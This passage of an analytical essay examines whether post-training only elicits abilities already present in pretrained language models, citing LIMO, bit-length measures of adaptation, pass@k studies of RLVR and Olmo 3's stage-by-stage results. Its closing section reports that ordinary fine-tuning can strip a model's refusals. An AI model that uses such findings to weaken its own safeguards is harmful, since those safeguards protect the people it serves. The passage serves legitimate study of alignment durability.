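Lambert accepts most of claim (a) but still thinks the hypothesis is wrong. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, he describes post-training as extracting and amplifying useful behaviours from the base model. He compares it to Formula 1, where teams start the year with a new chassis and engine but gain more from aerodynamic changes during the season than from the new chassis. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model. Better post-training raised its average score on a set of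 evaluations from 35 to 48, with most of its pretraining left unchanged.

Lambert objects to the word "superficial". He argues that a few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but that these gains do not always carry over to harder tasks. Post-training can also change how a model works through a problem, which matters far more than tone. He agrees with Raghavendra and colleagues that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that it appeared in the pretraining data.

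### Eight hundred solutions

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied LIMA's approach to competition mathematics and got a result that seems to contradict the slow power law. The table compares Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on LIMO's 800 examples with the same model fine-tuned on two much larger datasets. AIME is a difficult American school competition, and MATH500 is a broader set of competition problems.

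| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| LIMO, 800 examples | 63.3% | 95.6% |
| OpenThoughts, 114,000 examples | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| NuminaMath, 100,000 examples | 6.5% | 59.2% |

These figures are from the current version of the paper. The first version used 817 examples and reported 57.1% on AIME 2024. Qwen2.5 came out after that competition, so its training data might have included the problems. The project's page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), reports that the first version scored a lower but still impressive 44.6% on AIME 2025, which was held after Qwen2.5's release.

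The score also rose outside mathematics, from 48.0% to 70.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Eight hundred mathematics solutions can hardly have taught the model much biology or chemistry, so this looks like elicitation. The earlier training clearly mattered a great deal, because in the paper's first version an older Qwen model of the same size and architecture reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024 with the same recipe.

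However, "earlier training" here includes post-training, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Ye and colleagues call their base model, was already aligned. LIMO therefore cannot show that 800 examples are enough to make a base model good at mathematics. The small dataset also depended on a lot of training done elsewhere. The 800 solutions came from reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, and the researchers used other trained models to filter tens of millions of problems down to 2,125 hard ones.

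LIMO's method for picking the best 800 solutions bears on claim (b). A simple program scored each solution on its length and on how often it used words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". These are features of style, but a model that writes long, self-checking solutions gets more answers right, because it has more room to work and to catch mistakes. If the model's gain on AIME, from 16.5% to 63.3%, came from learning a format, then learning a format is not a superficial change.

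LIMO's examples are also much longer than those in the GSM8K experiments. A LIMO solution can run to 16,000 tokens, while a GSM8K solution is a few lines. Counting examples ignores this difference, so the LIMO finding that 800 examples are enough may not conflict with the GSM8K finding that 7,500 are not.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the count of examples with a count of bits. They define a task T as a set of possible inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score on average:

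C(T_δ) = the smallest length of P such that score(P) ≥ δ

For GSM8K at 90%, such a program would presumably be very long, since it would have to understand English and plan a solution. Now let the program use a language model whose weights are θ, without counting the weights towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = the smallest length of P such that score(P with access to θ) ≥ δ

The difference between C(T_δ) and C(T_δ | θ) is the amount of information the model contains about the task. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks C(T_δ) is high, but C(T_δ | θ) is low when θ is a pretrained model. The definition does not involve format, so it keeps something like (a) and (c) and drops (b).

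Earlier researchers had argued for the hypothesis from small datasets, small changes to the weights, or prompts alone. Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn each kind of adaptation into a Python program whose length they can measure:

- For fine-tuning on a small dataset, the program contains the compressed training examples and code that trains the model on them.
- For small changes to the weights, it contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they have already trained. Each weight usually takes 16 bits.
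- For prompting, as in URIAL, it contains a compressed prompt and code that puts it in front of every question.

The language model does the compression. A token to which it gives a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Text that the model predicts with high probability therefore adds almost nothing to the program's length, which comes mainly from tokens that the model rates as unlikely. Standard software libraries do not count towards the length.

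A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2% on GSM8K. With no examples or instructions, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Most of the shortest programs worked by prompting. If this one did too, 3,704 of its bits were routine scripts, and the compressed prompt took up only about 80 bytes.

Nobody could teach arithmetic and English comprehension in 545 bytes, so almost everything needed for that 72.2% must already have been in the pretrained model. This directly confirms claim (a) at this level of performance. Translation gave a similar result. A program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one.

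### Replies to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this framework to answer Raghavendra and colleagues, along with Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They read both as assuming that if a model already has an ability, a little fine-tuning should bring it to its best possible score. The new definition does not require this, because each target score has its own complexity. Olmo3-32B reaches 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits and 78.4% with one of about 1.2 million bits, which is some 275 times as long and the size of an ordinary image file. Even their largest programs did not substantially improve on that score.

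This is a good answer to the power law, since scores can rise quickly with the first few examples and slowly after that. Even if it is right, a developer who wants the best score may still need a lot of data, which was Raghavendra and colleagues' practical point.

They argue against Chen and colleagues' definition of superficial knowledge as whatever retraining the final layer can recover. On Olmo3-7B, retraining that layer gave lower accuracy on GSM8K than other methods and required longer programs. The final layer has hundreds of millions of weights, so a change confined to it can contain far more information than a short prompt, even though the prompt affects every layer. An ability that retraining the final layer cannot recover may still be easy to recover in another way.

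### Before and after post-training

The researchers also compared models at different points in training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever program they used. After pretraining, its best score was 67.6%, but reaching that took a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training had made good performance reachable with a short program, which is roughly what elicitation should do.

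The post-training data for these models included training problems from GSM8K, and a model already trained on such problems needs few further instructions to solve similar ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the effect.

All the measured lengths are also upper bounds, because no procedure can find the shortest program in general, and these bounds can be very loose. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed 50 billion bits to reach its best GSM8K score after pretraining. That is about the size of all its weights, so the program presumably contained a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The training data for this task is only about 30 million bits, so a program that repeated the training from the data should be over a thousand times shorter. The researchers make the same argument against a rival method that stores one bit for every weight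 changed in fine-tuning.

The framework also sets no length below which adaptation counts as superficial, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose one. They measure only the length of the finished program, so a prompt counts as short even if it took a long search to find. They cannot measure C(T_δ), the complexity of a task without a model, so they have to assume that these tasks are complex to begin with.

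SmolLM3's results leave the most room for doubt about claim (a). Its best score on GSM8K was 58.4% after pretraining and 82.8% after post-training. In between, it was trained on 3.2 trillion tokens in an intermediate stage called "mid-training" and on 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training. No program the researchers tried on the pretrained model closed this 24-point gap. The later training may have taught the model something new, or an undiscovered program may elicit the same performance from the pretrained model.

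## Reinforcement learning and the depth of RLHF

The "depth" of RLHF can mean how much information the training has to supply, how much of the model's processing it changes, or how well the result lasts under further training. A change can be deep in one of these senses but not the others. For example, a short prompt supplies far less information than a retrained final layer but affects more of the model's processing, and its effect lasts only while the prompt is present.

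Much of the recent research on what reinforcement learning adds concerns mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

### Many tries at one problem

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each problem, and a program scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO, the most common method, makes answers that score above the average for that problem more likely and those below it less likely. If every answer is wrong, all the scores equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

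RLVR therefore builds on things the model already gets right occasionally. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model solves a problem in 2% of tries, its pass@256 (the chance that at least one of 256 tries succeeds) is 1 − 0.98^256, or about 99%. If RLVR raises its success rate to 80%, pass@1 goes up 40-fold, but the base model could already solve the problem.

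RLVR can even lower the average pass@k over a whole test when k is large. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 2% of tries, and RLVR raises that rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. On six mathematics benchmarks, they compared LLaMA and Qwen base models with versions trained with RLVR but not SFT. The RLVR versions did better with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 tries. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

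Lucky guesses probably explain little of this result, even though so many tries give a model more chances to reach the right number. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The same pattern appeared in code, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

They also make a stronger claim, that the base model already contains every reasoning path the RLVR model uses. The evidence for this is thinner. Part of it is that the base model gave high probability to the RLVR model's answers, which they checked on only two competition problems.

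By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek R1 (trained on the stronger model's written solutions) clearly beat its base model along the whole pass@k curve. Distillation is a form of SFT, so this is evidence against the idea that SFT can only teach a format. The result makes sense because written solutions can include steps the model might never have tried, while a reward only indicates whether the model's own attempts were right.

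### Moving the limit

An average pass@256 that stays flat or falls can hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that ordinary RLVR let the model solve some it couldn't solve before, but also made it lose the ability to solve others. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theory of when the pass@k curves of the base and RL models cross. Roughly, they must cross if training leaves the model unable to solve enough of the hard problems that the base model solves only rarely, but otherwise they may not. This would reconcile Yue and colleagues' result with a later one in which prolonged training kept the RL model ahead.

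Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to move the limit deliberately. They gave each model 256 tries at each training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. They then trained the model to imitate worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, which they had prepared with a teacher model, and applied RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times for each of five models. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed on 538 test problems in total. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these but failed on 38 they had previously solved.

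The teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation, so the gain does not come from RLVR alone. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first try and only 23.3% of them within 256 tries. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.0% for Qwen3-8B on the same exam with a single try, allowing very long answers. Cai and colleagues' test settings must have lowered the model's scores, perhaps by cutting its answers short, and some of the gain may come from learning to work within those settings. The most relevant result is for Qwen2.5-7B, which is clearly a base model. Its pass@256 on AIME 2024 rose from 40.0% to 52.2% with the curriculum and fell to 26.7% with ordinary RLVR.

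Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that RLVR can create a new ability without any teacher by making single steps more reliable. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time will complete a five-step problem in 0.3^5, or 0.24%, of tries. Raising each step to 70% increases this to 17%. To test the idea, they trained models, most of them already instruction-tuned, on single operations in four made-up algebraic systems. One system involved adding and subtracting distances written in a cipher. The test problems chained two to five operations. Of the problems that a starting model had never solved in 128 tries, training made 22.6% solvable in at least one try in eight, with an average success rate of about 60% on those problems.

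Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many times a model must fail before we say it lacks the ability. A model that succeeds on 0.24% of tries has a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 tries and a 92% chance in 1,024. Wang and colleagues say that RLVR may add no new knowledge, but they count reliably combining old skills as a new capability. That definition is reasonable, since most users ask only once. By this definition, claim (a) holds for knowledge but fails for some capabilities.

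### Which tokens change

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined which tokens in the answers account for the gain from RLVR. RLVR had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model answer the problems again, but inserted the RL model's choice wherever the two models disagreed on the most probable next token. This affected about 4% of tokens and brought the score to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain.

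Four percent is still about 250 tokens in an average answer, and each one influences every token after it. The insertions made the base model's answers almost twice as long. In one successful answer, the RL model's "Wait" came right after a final sum and led into a check for double-counting.

Part of the gain comes from something that looks like style. The RL model usually opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. Copying other habits mechanically did not help. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its score to 4.5%. In the successful answers the researchers examined, about three quarters of the insertions were ordinary changes of wording. The RL model seems to have learned which choice helps at a given point, and simple rules did not capture this.

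At k = 256, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The base model with insertions solved 67.5%, clearly more than the RL model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. So the RL model's choices can help more than its own pass@256 indicates. But this hybrid runs both models at every step, so its score does not show what the base model could do alone.

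A small change in tokens does not necessarily mean a small change in processing. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that RLVR changes the final output distribution but not how a model internally represents arithmetic errors. That would make RLVR shallow in this respect, but the finding covers only one kind of representation, and Laubrock found that other post-training made important changes in the middle layers.

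### Thirteen trained numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small an RLVR update can be and still improve a model. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained an adapter of 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. RLVR raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while SFT on the same 13 parameters raised it to 83%. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RLVR.

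The starting model was already post-trained, so this experiment does not show that 26 bytes can turn a base model into an assistant. The size of the gain is also uncertain. One table in the paper, which takes its baselines from another study, lists the model at 88.2% before this training and 91.8% after, a gain of 3.6 points. The gain was larger on harder tests. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion weights trained, so the 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the full gain.

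Morris and colleagues explain the difference from SFT in terms of information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit. Their GSM8K training used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits in total, or about 11 kilobytes. With SFT, the model has to learn to predict every word of the example solutions, including details that do not affect correctness. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

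RLVR was thus shallow here in the sense that its update contained little information. However, weight matrices throughout the network share the 13 numbers, so the update can alter processing in every layer.

### One base model, stage by stage

None of the RLVR results measures the effect of RLHF. LIMA's comparison with DaVinci003 could not isolate it either, because the two had different base models. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a version after each stage of post-training. After SFT came direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and then RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for the 32B reasoning model:

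| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR, 750 steps | RLVR, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Rare facts (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
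| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

General knowledge barely changed after SFT, as claim (a) predicts. The chat score rose most during DPO, but longer RLVR erased that gain. RLVR nearly doubled the score for following precise instructions, which its training data targeted. It also raised the safety score a lot, although its training prompts covered only mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

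Olmo 3's DPO stage resembled RLHF but used no human judgements. In each pair of answers, a strong Qwen model wrote the better one and a very small model wrote the worse one. More SFT on the strong model's answers had made Olmo 3 worse, but the same kind of answers helped when training contrasted them with bad ones. Preference training can therefore add something that imitation does not, which is consistent with the AlpacaFarm experiment, where RLHF added 11 points to SFT.

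Ettinger and colleagues scored the base models on different tests, so SFT's contribution can't be worked out from the table. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 versions of the 7B model, including the base, under the same conditions. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of problems in one try, while the reasoning model solved 92% after SFT and 93% after all three stages. With 16 tries, every version solved 94% to 97%. Nearly all of the single-try improvement therefore came from SFT, which made the model more reliable on problems the base could usually solve within 16 tries. But GSM8K is easy for these models, and Olmo 3's "base" had already been trained on instructions and reasoning traces in an intermediate stage.

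They also measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. In the reasoning model, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety and DPO another 4%. In the ordinary chat model, which learned from more varied examples, SFT removed 38% and DPO another 23%. This is the narrowing that claim (b) describes, but the amount at each stage seems to depend on the data. RLVR applied directly to the base model kept 93% of the variety.

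### How long refusals and values last

Later training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data typically makes chat models comply with many more harmful requests, sometimes after as few as 100 examples. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. That would also explain why refusals can be recovered. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that a model may still internally represent a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing.

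Whether a model keeps its refusals after further fine-tuning depends heavily on the training data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that an aligned model's harmfulness score was 1.01 before fine-tuning on ordinary harmless data and 1.00 afterwards, but that other data with harmless answers did weaken its refusals.

A behaviour learned from a few examples can't necessarily be undone by a few more. The number of examples needed to teach it depends mostly on how close the base model already was to the behaviour, whereas its durability depends on whether later training works against it. LIMA learned to hold a conversation from 30 dialogues, and further training on conversations would presumably strengthen that ability. Extensive training does not guarantee durability either, since Llama-2-chat had gone through RLHF and still lost nearly all its refusals in Chen and colleagues' test.

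The opinions a model expresses can be more durable. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points in post-training and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. SFT set these stances early, and which stances it set depended on the fine-tuning data. On immigration, one dataset of real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer from a Llama 3 base model by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca's examples raised the probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supporting answer by 15.

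Preference training on a popular dataset then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call these shifts minimal, which seems too strong, since PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, raised support for action on climate change by 20 points. They attribute the small shifts to the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets, which usually express similar values. When they built pairs whose answers took clearly different stances, preference training did reshape the model's values. A small effect from RLHF may therefore be due more to the preference data than to any limit of the method.

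We also can't infer much about a model's goals from where its capabilities came from. Reversing one sign in a chess program can make it choose the worst move instead of the best, even though it judges positions as well as before. A language model could likewise get nearly all its knowledge from pretraining while a small amount of post-training determines what it uses that knowledge for. Neither pass@k nor a GSM8K score measures this. Bhatia and colleagues' questions come closer, but they record the opinions a model gives when asked, and it may not act on those opinions when it works on a task.
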